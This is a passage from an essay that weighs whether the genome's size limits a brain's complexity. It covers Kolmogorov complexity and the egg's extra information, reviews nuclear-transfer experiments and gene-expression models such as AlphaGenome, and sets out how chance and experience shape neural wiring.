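The third term is the number of bits needed to mark where the number t ends. For 10³⁰ steps, the two terms in t come to about 112 bits, or 14 bytes. When one cell signals to another, F already determines the signal and the second cell's response. More interactions therefore lengthen the description only by increasing t, and the description grows with the logarithm of t. Any inputs from outside the process go into the first term, along with s₀ and F.

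The result can look as though it has gained far more than that. Rule 30 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. When the row starts with a single black cell, the centre cell's successive colours look like a series of coin tosses. Yet *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) reports a 74.5-bit program that produces the first 500 of them.

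Random events do add to the description of a particular brain. If one decides which of two neurons a growing axon reaches, recording the outcome takes one more bit. A million independent fifty-fifty events add about a million bits, because hardly any sequence of outcomes has a shorter description. A species-generic emulation doesn't have to copy these outcomes, since it can generate its own. Bennett imagines an Earth in which a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random, replaces every accident of history. The complex things on that Earth would have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth as those on our Earth.

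Inputs from outside also add information, potentially a great deal. *Brain on DVD* (2008), a blog post, allows up to 100 bits per second for each neuron. At that rate, the roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves could carry as many bits as the genome holds, 6.2 billion, in about half a minute. The post applies the rate to all 10¹¹ neurons, which would cut the time to under a millisecond, but this greatly overestimates outside input because most neurons receive their signals from other neurons. Hardly any of the input leaves a lasting trace, but if even one bit in a million did, the total over a few years of childhood would exceed the genome's.

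Growth can also add information even without chance or inputs, if we measure information by the length of the shortest program that produces a result within a set time. The program that applies F t times generally takes at least t steps, so a strict enough time limit rules it out. Aaronson points out that the length of the shortest remaining program can then grow much faster than log t. By this measure, a finished brain can contain much more information than the egg, because anyone without the time to simulate the growth needs a list of its results. Myers never mentioned a time limit, but he and other biologists may have something close to this in mind, since they can't work out what a brain will look like by thinking about the genome sequence.

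Myers also compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and announces how little information it takes to create operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word. He added that a perfect emulator of the chip wouldn't come with a copy of the game *Halo: Reach*. That is true, because programmers write the game separately and the chip receives it as input. The comparison fits what people learn, since a perfect copy of a newborn's brain would not know French, but it doesn't fit innate traits such as the cough reflex, which nobody has to teach a baby. The cough reflex is more like the circuits that the factory builds into the chip, and the chip's design files do limit how complex those circuits can be.

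The analogy also makes the missing input seem more specific than it is. *Halo: Reach* is one exact file, but a child can grow up in Lagos or Oslo, speaking any language, and develop a normal human brain. The visual system needs light to develop fully, so an emulation of a generic human brain would need some sort of upbringing, but a very wide range of upbringings would work.

### Finding a short program

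A million-line program for the brain might exist and, like an encryption key, be impossible to find by searching in practice. Levin devised a method that is guaranteed to work in principle. It runs all programs in turn and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If some program p produces the target in t steps, the search finds one within about

2^|p| × t = 2^(|p| + log₂ t) steps,

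up to a constant factor. The exponent is the quantity that Kt minimises, and this is why Levin took the logarithm of the time. For Kurzweil's 25 million bytes, |p| is 200 million, and 2^|p| is a number with about 60 million digits.

Most practical searches score each candidate by how much of the target it reproduces and try to improve the score. Silva proved that this can fail as badly as searching blindly. The difficulty depends on how many parts of a program have to change together before the score changes at all. If each part has 53 alternatives and ten parts must all be right at once, a search may have to score around 10¹⁷ candidates. Under certain conditions, each bit of prior knowledge about the program's structure at best halves the number of candidates.

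Examining a program's output can avoid a long search. In one of Silva's examples, a program hides a binary number, and every wrong guess scores zero. If the number has 50 digits, a search that uses only the scores needs about 560 trillion guesses on average. But anyone who examines the first term of the program's output can work out the number with a few arithmetic operations per digit. Kurzweil's plan to study brains region by region is more like examining the output than guessing, so it is much more sensible than a search through programs.

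Even when a short, fast program for a target exists, finding it might be infeasible. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since no efficient method is publicly known for recovering the primes on an ordinary computer. Silva proves that if one-way functions exist, then for some families of targets that all have short, fast programs, every efficient method fails to find such a program in almost every case. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem by Liu and Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard, on average, to calculate the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a given time. Nobody has shown that the brain is a target whose short program is hard to find in this way.

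People might also find code that does a brain circuit's job without understanding the circuit. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of about thirty neurons that produce a rhythm in the gut of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have had the wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how the circuit works, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. The essay argues that anything useful a circuit does must have a reasonably simple description, however messy the mechanism. That is encouraging for people who want software with the brain's abilities, but code that only reproduces the rhythm would not be an emulation of the circuit.

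### What a short description saves

If a brain consists of a few kinds of parts repeated many times, programmers can write the code for each kind once and use it for every copy. They also have fewer kinds to study and test. A small genome is decent evidence that at least some of this reduction in work is possible.

A rule for the wiring could also save memory at first. If a rule fixes which neurons connect, the computer can work out each connection's address when needed instead of storing it. This frees half of Sandberg and Bostrom's 8,000 terabytes but requires extra operations. The starting strengths could come from a rule and a random number generator. As the brain learns, however, the computer has to store the changes, and the rule becomes less and less useful as a substitute for a full record. Kurzweil himself put the state of a mature brain at thousands of trillions of bytes, close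 to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure.

Sharing code doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Two neurons of the same type receive different signals, so the computer has to run the code separately for each, just as it repeats the Mandelbrot formula for each pixel. Modellers might find regularities that let them skip some of the work. For example, the lower half of the Mandelbrot set mirrors the upper half, so a program needs to calculate only one. But that saving comes from the symmetry, not from the short formula. The Burning Ship, a relative of the Mandelbrot set, has a formula that is almost as short but lacks this symmetry, so a computer has to calculate both halves.

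## Whether the genome means anything without the cell

The proof that an undisturbed process adds almost no information requires a full description of the starting state and of the rule that changes it. For a brain, the starting state is a fertilised egg and the rule is physics and chemistry, but Kurzweil counted only the egg's DNA.

Imagine a jukebox that holds a thousand songs. Someone types in a three-digit number, which is about ten bits, and several minutes of music come out. Nobody would conclude that the song contains ten bits, because the jukebox holds the rest. DNA might be like the three-digit number. The egg, its chemistry and the laws of physics are the reading machinery that turns a DNA sequence into an organism, and the length of the sequence limits the complexity of a brain only if we know how much the machinery contributes:

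K(design) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg | genome) + K(physics) + small terms

The second term on the right is what the rest of the egg adds to its genome. *On Programs and Genomes* (Werner, 2011) gives a similar inequality with a further term for the environment. Kurzweil and Myers could both accept it, but they would disagree about how large the other terms are.

### Proteins and their partners

Myers wrote in his first post that the genome is "not the program; it's the data". The program, in his view, is the organism's ontogeny, which emerges as regulatory DNA and the environment interact. His example is RHEB, a protein that inhibits one group of proteins and activates another, which starts the production of still other proteins. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others. They could not have worked it out from RHEB's sequence alone, and what RHEB does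 in a given cell also depends on the state of the other proteins there and in neighbouring cells.

Myers is right that this makes proteins very hard to predict. But RHEB sticks to its partners because of their shapes and electric charges, which follow from their amino acid sequences and from chemistry. The genome already contains those sequences. Twenty thousand kinds of protein can form about 200 million pairs. A list of the pairs that bind would be long, but it would follow from information we have already counted.

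In 2010, Myers also listed protein folding among the unsolved problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shape of most single proteins from their sequences, so solving that problem turned out not to require a living cell. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence.

Physics probably adds very little to the description. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that a genome doesn't have to encode how proteins fold, membranes stretch or cells stick together. These things happen anyway, and the genome only has to steer them. The same physics operates in slugs and oak trees, so it can't contain much that is specific to human brains. The basic equations are also short. But a simulation that used only those equations would be far too slow, and the shortcuts needed to make it usable can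 take a lot of code.

### What else is in the egg

Besides DNA, the egg contains proteins, RNA (working copies of genes), membranes and mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Narbonne, Simpson and Gurdon (2011), in *Deficient Induction Response in a Xenopus Nucleocytoplasmic Hybrid*, note that the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, sets the embryo's orientation, the way it first divides and the timing of early development.

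The usual reply is that the genome built the egg too. According to Mitchell and Cheney, the DNA of the previous generation directs which proteins the egg receives and how its chromosomes are packaged. *Reductionism Redux* (Rosenberg, 1997) describes how this works in the fruit fly. Cells next to the developing egg make RNA from a gene called *bicoid*, and the RNA sticks to the end of the egg that will become the head. After fertilisation, the egg uses this RNA to make a protein, which spreads towards the other end and becomes less concentrated along the way. Different concentrations switch different genes on and off, which starts dividing the body into segments. The embryo's own DNA doesn't determine which end becomes the head, but the gene that marks that end is in its mother's DNA.

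This reply has a gap. Every egg comes from an earlier cell, in an unbroken line that goes back billions of years, so no genome has ever had to build a cell from nothing. Something could have passed from cell to cell without being in the DNA of the nucleus. Mitochondria, for example, have a small genome of their own, which in humans is about 16,600 letters long and adds about four kilobytes at two bits per letter.

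A rough count suggests how much information the egg could hold beyond its genome. Suppose the egg has a separate setting for the amount of each of 20,000 proteins and 20,000 kinds of RNA, at ten bits each. That is 50 kilobytes, or 5 megabytes if the amounts also differ between a hundred regions of the egg. The count leaves out the exact position of every molecule because no two eggs have the same positions, yet most normal eggs work.

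Epigenetic marks, chemical tags that affect which genes a cell uses, must be counted separately. The best-known tag, a methyl group, attaches mainly where a C comes before a G, and the human genome has about 28 million of these sites. One bit per site, in both copies of the genome, makes 7 megabytes. That is a large overestimate, because mammals erase most of these tags in the early embryo and again in the cells that will become eggs and sperm. The main exceptions are the tags on imprinted genes, which depend on which parent the gene came from. Embryos need these tags, but humans have only one or two hundred imprinted genes, and DNA and the parent's sex largely determine how they are tagged.

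The total is about 12 megabytes, or less than 2 per cent of the uncompressed genome. It leaves out some information, such as the arrangement of the cell's internal skeleton, so it could easily be several times too low. But it would have to be several hundred million times too low to close the gap between the genome and the 8,000 terabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a finished brain.

Werner gives another reason for thinking that the egg contributes little. If the egg held the organism's complexity, it would have to change whenever the organism evolved, and mutations in DNA could hardly produce the variety of living things. This is a good argument about features that differ between species, but a weaker one about anything all animal cells share, since that could have stayed the same while DNA changed.

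### Eggs with another species' nucleus

Biologists can separate the contributions of egg and nucleus by taking them from different species. In *Cytoplasmic Impact on Cross-Genus Cloned Fish Derived from Transgenic Common Carp* (2005), Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the nuclei of goldfish eggs with nuclei from common carp. The seven cloned fish they obtained had only carp DNA in their nuclei, but their number of vertebrae was in the goldfish range.

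*Nuclear transplantation in teleosts* (1984) describes the reverse combination, with crucian nuclei in carp eggs. Both papers place the crucian in the same species as the goldfish. This time the number of vertebrae matched the species that supplied the nucleus, as did the throat teeth, the scales along the side and the barbels (the whisker-like feelers that carp have around the mouth). Both experiments therefore produced the goldfish number of vertebrae, although the eggs came from different species. The egg may have set the number in 2005, or mixed embryos may tend towards the goldfish number for some other reason.

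If the egg did set the number of vertebrae, it supplied little information, since picking one number out of sixteen takes four bits. A goldfish mother's DNA helped make the egg, so those four bits may have come from DNA one generation back. Breeding from the clones could test this. If their eggs, made under the direction of carp DNA, produced fish with the carp number of vertebrae, then the goldfish number depended on DNA all along.

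In mammals, the method works between close relatives. *The Complexities of Interspecies Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (Pankammoon, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) lists African wildcats from domestic cat eggs, grey wolves from dog eggs, a Bactrian camel from a dromedary egg and a gaur (a wild ox) from a cow egg. The more distantly related the two species are, the fewer embryos reach the blastocyst stage, when they are hollow balls of cells. *Interspecific Nuclear Transfer Blastocysts Reconstructed from Arabian Oryx Somatic Cells* reports that about 9 per cent of embryos with oryx nuclei in cow eggs reached that stage. Most embryos that combine two species stop developing earlier, when their own genome should take over from the molecules in the egg.

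These failures don't necessarily show that the egg contains a large part of the plan, because a single incompatibility can stop an embryo from developing. Several of the faults that Pankammoon and colleagues describe are of this kind. Mitochondria need proteins made from their own genes to fit together with proteins made from genes in the nucleus, and in monkey–cow embryos a mismatch between the two may have left the cells short of energy. Increasing the amount of a single protein, nucleolin, helped more sheep–cow embryos reach the blastocyst stage.

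The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a dog's egg is very like a wolf's. A wolf nucleus would probably develop in it even if eggs contained a great deal of information. Nuclear transfer can reveal differences between eggs, but it can't measure what all mammalian eggs share.

### Do genes have a special role?

Philosophers and biologists have argued about where an organism's form comes from since long before anyone knew about DNA. In the eighteenth century, Caspar Friedrich Wolff and Charles Bonnet studied chick embryos and largely agreed on what they saw, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development* (2022). But Wolff concluded that form appears gradually, while Bonnet concluded that it is there from the start and only grows.

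Developmental systems theory is a modern challenge to the idea that form is already present in the genes. Its best-known defenders include Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray. They hold that an organism inherits many resources, including its genes, the cell, its surroundings and sometimes a culture, and that genes have no special status as the carriers of information.

The argument relies on the ordinary meaning of information, in which one thing carries information about another if the two vary together. In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the young. Among eggs with the same DNA, temperature carries one bit about sex and the genes carry none. Differences in DNA carry information about other traits when the eggs are all at the same temperature. Whether a factor counts as message or background depends on what we hold fixed.

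In reply, the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that genes carry information in a stronger sense, because natural selection has shaped them to produce particular results, much as a programmer shapes code. A more modest defence is that genes do code, but only for the order of amino acids in proteins. Mitchell and Cheney accept that a gene is literally a blueprint for its protein, but think the genome as a whole has no such direct relation to the body. They find developmental systems theory open-minded but "decidedly vague".

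For limiting the complexity of a brain, the amount of information a resource carries matters more than its status. Temperature gives the turtles one bit. Genes may carry information in the same sense, but they can carry vastly more of it. The inequality at the start of the section treats every resource equally and adds up their contributions.

The theory does show how a genome could be misleadingly small. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, describe developmental compression. If an outside source reliably provides a signal that a developing organism needs, evolution can drop the genes that used to provide it. The genome then gets shorter without the organism getting simpler. Anyone who wants to grow a brain in software has to supply the missing signal, so the total information needed must include a description of it.

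### Could someone compute an embryo?

The biologist Sydney Brenner once told a meeting that people would one day compute a mouse from its DNA sequence alone. In a 1994 interview, Web of Stories' *Are organisms computable by their DNA?*, he corrected this to DNA sequences "and some initial conditions". He used "compute" to mean understanding the algorithm well enough to build a mouse.

Also in 1994, the embryologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether someone with a total description of the fertilised egg could predict how the embryo would develop. The description would consist of the DNA sequence and the location of all the proteins and RNA. He thought the calculation might have to follow every cell, but could be feasible if a simpler description of cells was good enough. Wolpert (2010), in *Development*, suggests that the egg is not computable, though people will be able to simulate some aspects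 of its growth.

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg defended the more hopeful view. He noted that calling an embryo "computable" could be trivially true, since an embryo is a physical machine and some function describes what it does. The claim is interesting only if the function starts from molecules, treats cells only as something to explain in terms of molecules, and is simple enough for people to write down.

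Rosenberg's main evidence was a fruit fly gene called *eyeless*. The biologist Walter Gehring and his team switched it on in parts of the fly where it is normally silent, and eyes grew on the wings, legs and antennae. The photoreceptors in these eyes responded to light. Gehring estimated that making an eye takes about 2,500 genes, all of which *eyeless* controls directly or indirectly. The corresponding mouse gene had the same effect in flies. Rosenberg concluded that the eye must be computable from DNA and proteins, at least in principle.

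But *eyeless* does this only inside a living fly cell that already has the other 2,500 genes. A mouse gene can start the growth of a fly's eye because it works as a switch and contains almost none of the eye's design. The experiment shows that a very simple signal can set off a complicated process, as Myers and the developmental systems theorists would expect. It doesn't show whether the rest of the process depends on anything besides the fly's genome. Rosenberg answered that if molecules can explain the embryo, it would be a double standard to say they can't explain the mother's ovary that made the egg, since the ovary developed from an egg too.

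Some critics said that Wolpert's "total description" was incomplete, since an egg is more than its sequence and a map of its molecules. They also said that predicting an embryo isn't the same as understanding it. Others argued that biologists still need concepts such as "limb" and "signalling centre" to explain development, even when they know all the genes. Keller (1999), in *Elusive locus of control in biological development*, objected to the phrase "genetic program" because it assumes that DNA contains the plan of procedure for development. Keller thought that the instructions, so far as there are any, are spread throughout the fertilised egg.

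Only the complaint about the incomplete description affects the limit on complexity, and it can be fixed by including whatever is missing. Rosenberg thought the real disagreement was about how complicated the function is. If the 2,500 genes followed 2²⁵⁰⁰ different rules, he wrote, nobody could use the function in practice. A genome is too small to specify that many independent rules, so most would have to follow from a much smaller number of facts about sequences and chemistry. Working out the rules from those facts could still take more computing than anyone will ever have.

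### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a short code and expand it again. Its encoder might reduce each picture of a horse to a hundred numbers, and its decoder turns any such set of numbers into a picture. Given new numbers, the decoder produces a horse that nobody has photographed. No single number stands for the mane or the tail, because all the numbers together affect the whole picture.

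In this comparison, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the code and the growing embryo is the decoder. The comparison explains why biologists rarely find a gene for a particular body part, and why small changes in DNA usually produce a slightly different animal rather than disordered cells.

The comparison at first seems very damaging to Kurzweil's argument. A decoder network that draws horses from a hundred numbers may need millions of numbers of its own, which contain most of what it has learned about horses. We can then learn almost nothing about how complicated a horse is from the length of the code. If cells were decoders of this kind, the genome would be like the number typed into the jukebox.

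Mitchell and Cheney note that an artificial decoder exists before it receives the code, whereas an embryo builds its decoders as it grows. The first decoder consists of the proteins in the egg, and later ones arise as genes switch one another on. Most of the decoder's information is therefore in the genome too, and we have already counted it, which largely removes the problem. But the comparison is still loose, and Mitchell and Cheney do not calculate how much the starting decoder adds.

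### Reading DNA without growing anything

Neural networks that take DNA as input partly test how much can be learned from a sequence without an embryo. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes in a million letters of DNA at a time. For human DNA, it predicts 5,930 sets of measurements, such as how strongly different cell types express each gene, where they cut and join RNA, and which stretches of DNA are open to proteins. It matched or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting how a mutation changes such measurements.

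It is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. Avsec and colleagues compared its predictions with 17,675 measured effects of single-letter differences on gene expression. The correlation was 0.50 when direction was included and 0.10 for size alone, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Predicting gene expression from whole genomes is harder still. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested whether AlphaGenome could predict from people's DNA who would express a gene more strongly. Predicted and measured expression were negatively correlated in 971 (28 per cent) of 3,430 combinations of tissue and gene, drawn from 300 selected genes. In those cases, the model tended to rank people in the wrong order. An earlier model, Enformer, did so in 55 per cent. Much simpler methods did better than either, but they were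 trained on measurements from individual people.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on DNA alone to predict the next letter in genomes from across the living world. It can often recognise harmful mutations because they look unlike anything evolution has kept. Its largest version has 40 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a hundred times as much as the human genome. A much shorter program might do the same job, but in practice a shortcut for interpreting DNA quickly can be far larger than the DNA.

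Both models perform much better than Myers's posts would suggest, but they don't show that DNA can be read without a cell. AlphaGenome learned from measurements of real human and mouse cells, in which the machinery it imitates had already read the DNA. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* notes that judging whether a mutation causes disease still requires adding information about the relevant tissue, the stage of development and the likely target gene. AlphaGenome can predict what a liver cell does with a stretch of DNA because it was trained on data from liver cells, but it can't work out from the genome that a liver will form.

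## What chance and experience add as a brain grows

AlphaGenome's predictions about liver cells rely on data from liver cells that had already grown. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist who studies how genes wire fly brains, argues that nobody can avoid this dependence on growth. At each step, the products of some genes change which genes the cell will use next, and the resulting state may never have existed before. On this view, a genome is a procedure for growing a brain, and the only way to find out what the procedure produces is to carry it out.

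In one of the book's invented conversations, a geneticist claims to be able to predict the effects of hundreds of mutations. A robotics engineer calls this cheating, because geneticists know those effects only from having seen them before.

### Can anything replace the growing?

Hiesinger's main example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells like Rule 30. A cell turns white if it and its two neighbours are all the same colour, or if only its left neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns black. In the 1990s, Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Therefore, no general method can answer every question about what the pattern will eventually do. In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), a podcast interview, Hiesinger concludes that nobody can find row 1,000 without working through the rows before it.

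The proof covers only questions with no time limit, such as whether a certain shape will ever appear, and it leaves open whether there is a quicker route to row 1,000. Stephen Wolfram, who made these patterns famous, ran Rule 110 from a single black cell and found that after 2,780 steps it settles into behaviour that repeats every 240 steps. Anyone can now work out row one million without filling in all the rows before it. But Wolfram found the regularity by running the rule, so Hiesinger seems right about how people usually learn what such rules produce. Hiesinger uses Rule 110 to show that a short rule can have results nobody would guess, and he says it is far too simple to be a good model of a brain.

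Hiesinger was replying to AI researchers who draw the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. They say a gigabyte of genome is far too little to specify a brain, so nearly everything must come from learning. Hiesinger answers in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) that a gigabyte can produce "much much more information through a growth process". Without chance or outside input, growth adds information only in the sense that someone without time to run the process would have to write down a longer description of its result. His argument is therefore a reason to expect a long computation, but not longer instructions.

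It also applies only to people who start from the genome, not to those who scan or study a finished brain. Hiesinger answers that a copy would need every molecule. He imagines a mutation that makes an ordinary metabolic enzyme 5 per cent more active. This might not affect the heart or kidneys, but it might give one type of neuron less time to form its synapses, so that it forms fewer of one kind and more of another. Evolution could have used any such effect, so a copy can't safely leave out any molecule.

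That is a good reason to keep the enzyme in a simulation of growth, but a weaker reason to keep it in a simulation of the adult brain, because by then the enzyme has already affected the wiring, which a scan would record. Hiesinger's own work also suggests that brains tolerate a lot of interference. He says in the interview that researchers can kill half the cells in part of a young fly's visual system, and the survivors spread out and fill the space. A neuron that can't find its usual partner will generally connect to another one. He may still be right that leaving things out would produce something other than a human mind, but examples from development can't show how much an adult brain's behaviour depends on each molecule.

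### Is there a brain before experience?

In the open letter, Kurzweil wrote that the genome constrains the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Steven Novella, the neurologist who wrote *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, replied that no brain exists before that interaction. To develop, the visual cortex needs visual input, depth perception needs input from both eyes, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. The brain's environment also includes the rest of the body. Genes lay down neurons and connections in a pattern that depends on all this feedback, so Novella thinks the finished design contains information that the genome lacks.

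Experiments on kittens support him about vision. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for the first few months of life. When they opened it, hardly any cells in the visual cortex responded to it, although the eye was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had little effect. Biologists call this early stage a critical period. Hiesinger regards the need for input during critical periods as part of the genetic programme, since evolution selected genomes that would work in a world with light.

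However, some activity in a young brain arises without input from the outside world. Carla Shatz and her colleagues saw waves of activity sweep across the ferret's retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, before its cells could respond to light. These waves help sort the connections from the two eyes into separate layers in a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Neighbouring cells in one eye fire at nearly the same time, while cells in different eyes usually don't. Synapses strengthen when they are active at the same time as others on the same target cell, so inputs from one eye reinforce each other and displace inputs from the other eye. In monkeys, this sorting happens in the womb.

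Each wave starts at an unpredictable place, yet the layers come out much the same in every animal. Hassan and Hiesinger (2015), in *Beyond Molecular Codes*, count the process as genetically encoded because nothing outside the animal instructs the outcome. A computer program can use chance in the same way to estimate π, by scattering random points over a square and counting how many land inside a circle. Every run uses different points, but with enough of them the answer hardly varies, so a description of the method doesn't need to list the points.

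Hassan and Hiesinger give another example from flies. Each neuron selects at random from thousands of versions of a surface protein called Dscam1. Branches with the same version repel each other, so a neuron's own branches spread out instead of tangling. It doesn't matter which version a neuron makes, as long as its neighbours make different ones.

A brain can also develop much of its structure with almost no signalling between its neurons. In 2000, Matthijs Verhage and colleagues described mice that lacked a gene neurons need to release their chemical signals. The mice's brains developed normal layers, fibre pathways and synapses, but the neurons then began to die, apparently because they needed the signals to survive. The mice died at birth. So the genome and the cell can assemble the general structure of a mouse's brain up to birth without any experience. Novella's examples mostly come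 from after that point.

Many animals also depend on detailed behaviour that they never learned. Hiesinger gives the example of a spider, which can weave a web without being taught. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* argues that animals manage so well soon after birth mainly because of innate wiring. Kurzweil's limit doesn't require a clear point at which innate design is complete and learning begins, and Novella is right that there isn't one. We can instead ask how much a description of the brain would have to contain besides the genome, the cell and whatever input the brain needed.

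Novella also objects to the argument from repeated modules. He accepts that the modules exist but says that each copy has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body. In the first visual area of the cortex, those connections follow a simple map of the visual field, but nobody knows of a comparable map for the regions that store the sound, spelling and meaning of a word. Kurzweil's limit already covers these connections if the genome specifies them, and if they come from hearing and reading words, they are part of what a person learns. The objection therefore weakens Kurzweil's forecast of how soon researchers will understand the cortex more than it weakens his limit.

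### Same genome, different brain

Animals with the same genes give the most direct evidence of what besides genes affects a brain. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the brains of eight genetically identical *C. elegans* worms, from newly hatched to adult. Nearly every nerve fibre had its shape and position at birth, and most fibres that touched then still touched in adulthood. The number of synapses rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000, and most of the new ones formed where fibres already touched.

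Witvliet and colleagues found that about 43 per cent of the connections varied from worm to worm, and that these were mostly weak. In adults, a variable connection had 1.4 synapses on average, compared with 6.6 for a stable one, and the variable connections together contained only 16 per cent of all synapses. The worms grew up in the same standard conditions, though slight differences in experience could still explain some of the variation. Only two of the eight worms were adults, so the percentage might change with more animals. *A critique of pure learning* describes the worm's wiring as largely the same in every individual, which fits its strong connections better than its weak ones.

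The worm's genome has ample room to list every connection, so lack of space can't explain this variation. Presumably, fixing the weak connections exactly would have given worms little selective advantage. Recording one worm's variable connections would also take little space. An adult has about 1,900 connections, of which some 800 are variable, and specifying which 800 of the 41,000 possible pairings among 204 cells they are takes about 5,700 bits, or roughly 700 bytes.

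The Institut du Cerveau, a brain research institute in Paris, describes a model of how such wiring could develop, which tries out random connections and keeps the most useful. Each simulated worm developed slightly differently, but the average passed through the same stages as real worms. The model shows that a process involving chance can produce a reliable result, but not how a genome would specify that result, because the researchers gave the model the adult wiring as its goal.

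In flies, chance in the wiring can change behaviour. When researchers put a fruit fly between two black stripes that it can't reach, it walks back and forth between them. Some flies keep to a narrow path and others wander widely, and each fly walks much the same way when tested again days later. Breeding from the flies with the narrowest and widest paths made no difference to their offspring's paths. Twenty generations of inbreeding, which made the flies in each line nearly identical genetically, did not make their paths more alike.

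The researchers traced much of the difference to a group of neurons that connect the two sides of the visual system. Each sends its axon to one of two regions, depending on the random outcome of a competition between neighbouring cells. In 103 flies, the less symmetrical these connections were, the narrower the path (a correlation of −0.67, or about 45 per cent of the variation). When the researchers blocked the neurons' output, the correlation disappeared. When they covered one eye of flies that wandered, making their vision lopsided in another way, the flies walked straighter. This is strong evidence that the wiring affects the behaviour. TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, a summary for general readers, suggests that chance may also explain some differences between identical twins who grow up together. That is plausible, but such twins also have different experiences, so comparing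 them can't separate the two causes as clearly as the fly experiments do.

A study of mice shows how chance and experience get mixed up. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, Bogado Lopes, Senko and colleagues (2023) tracked 38 genetically identical mice for 12 weeks in a shared enclosure of 70 connected cages. The mice became less alike over time, as some kept exploring widely while others settled into smaller areas. The mice that explored more had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, although exploration accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in the number of new neurons. The sizes of different brain regions were also more closely correlated among the persistent explorers.

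An earlier experiment by Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment in female mice* (2018), compared 40 genetically identical mice in a rich environment with 40 in ordinary cages. The rich environment made individuals differ more, but only in some traits.

A small accident early in life might make one mouse slightly bolder, leading it to new places that change its brain further. But the brain scans came at the end, so differences in the brain could be a cause of the exploring as well as a result of it. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, it is still unclear how far the new neurons cause the differences between individuals.

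### Sending sight to the hearing cortex

If experience shapes the brain so much, the genome may not need to specify the details of each cortical region. In the best-known test of this idea, published in 1988, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets. They removed some of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals for hearing. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Some responded best to edges at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction, as cells in the visual cortex do.

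Sur's group later found that the rewired cortex had a map of edge angles, which a normal auditory cortex lacks, though the map was less orderly than the one in the visual cortex. The ferrets could also use the region to see. After they were trained to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound, they mostly went to the light spout when shown a light that only the rewired pathway could detect.

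The neuroscientists Steven Quartz and Terry Sejnowski (who also agreed with Kurzweil's figure of a million lines) drew on such findings in 1997 to argue that most of the cortex does not start with circuits for particular tasks. In their view, genes provide general ways of growing, and the activity that reaches a region guides its neurons to build circuits suited to the problem. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) cites them as a reason to doubt that each human ability depends on its own complicated inborn architecture.

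The ferret experiment supports a moderate version of this view. The same piece of cortex can evidently do at least part of two different jobs, so the two jobs don't need two entirely separate designs. But the rewired map was untidy, which suggests that the auditory cortex had some inborn features. The experiment also depended on the eye, the thalamus and the rules for growing axons, all of which develop reliably without learning. And we can infer little from it about brain regions outside the cortex, where circuits for breathing or vomiting probably have to work before experience can shape them.

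Hassan and Hiesinger mention similar flexibility in a child born without the right half of the brain. The left half developed maps of both sides of the visual field, and the child had nearly normal vision. No one could have a gene for that exact arrangement, but a general rule for sorting incoming fibres can produce it. These cases therefore help to explain how a short genome could be enough, even though they seem to weaken its role.

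### How much comes in, and how much stays

Posfai, in *An Exploration of Feasibility of Computing the Connectome Reveals Fundamental Features of Brain Development*, estimates that a brain receives more data from outside in four minutes than its chromosomes contain, and 40,000 times the genome over the first two years of life. (At a steady rate, two years of input would exceed 260,000 genomes, so the two figures agree only if the input flows for less than four hours a day.) Posfai concludes that most of the brain's complexity comes from outside. *Constructive connectomics* takes nearly the opposite view, that although a plain list of a mouse brain's connections would need about 10 terabytes, growth can produce them from a much more compact code.

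Raw input is a poor measure of what experience adds, because most of it is repetition. A baby who looks at a cot for a minute receives billions of bits through the optic nerves, but nearly all of them could be predicted from the first second. The brain also discards most of what isn't repetitive. And many experiences teach the same thing: a child can learn that unsupported objects fall by dropping a cup, a spoon or a toy.

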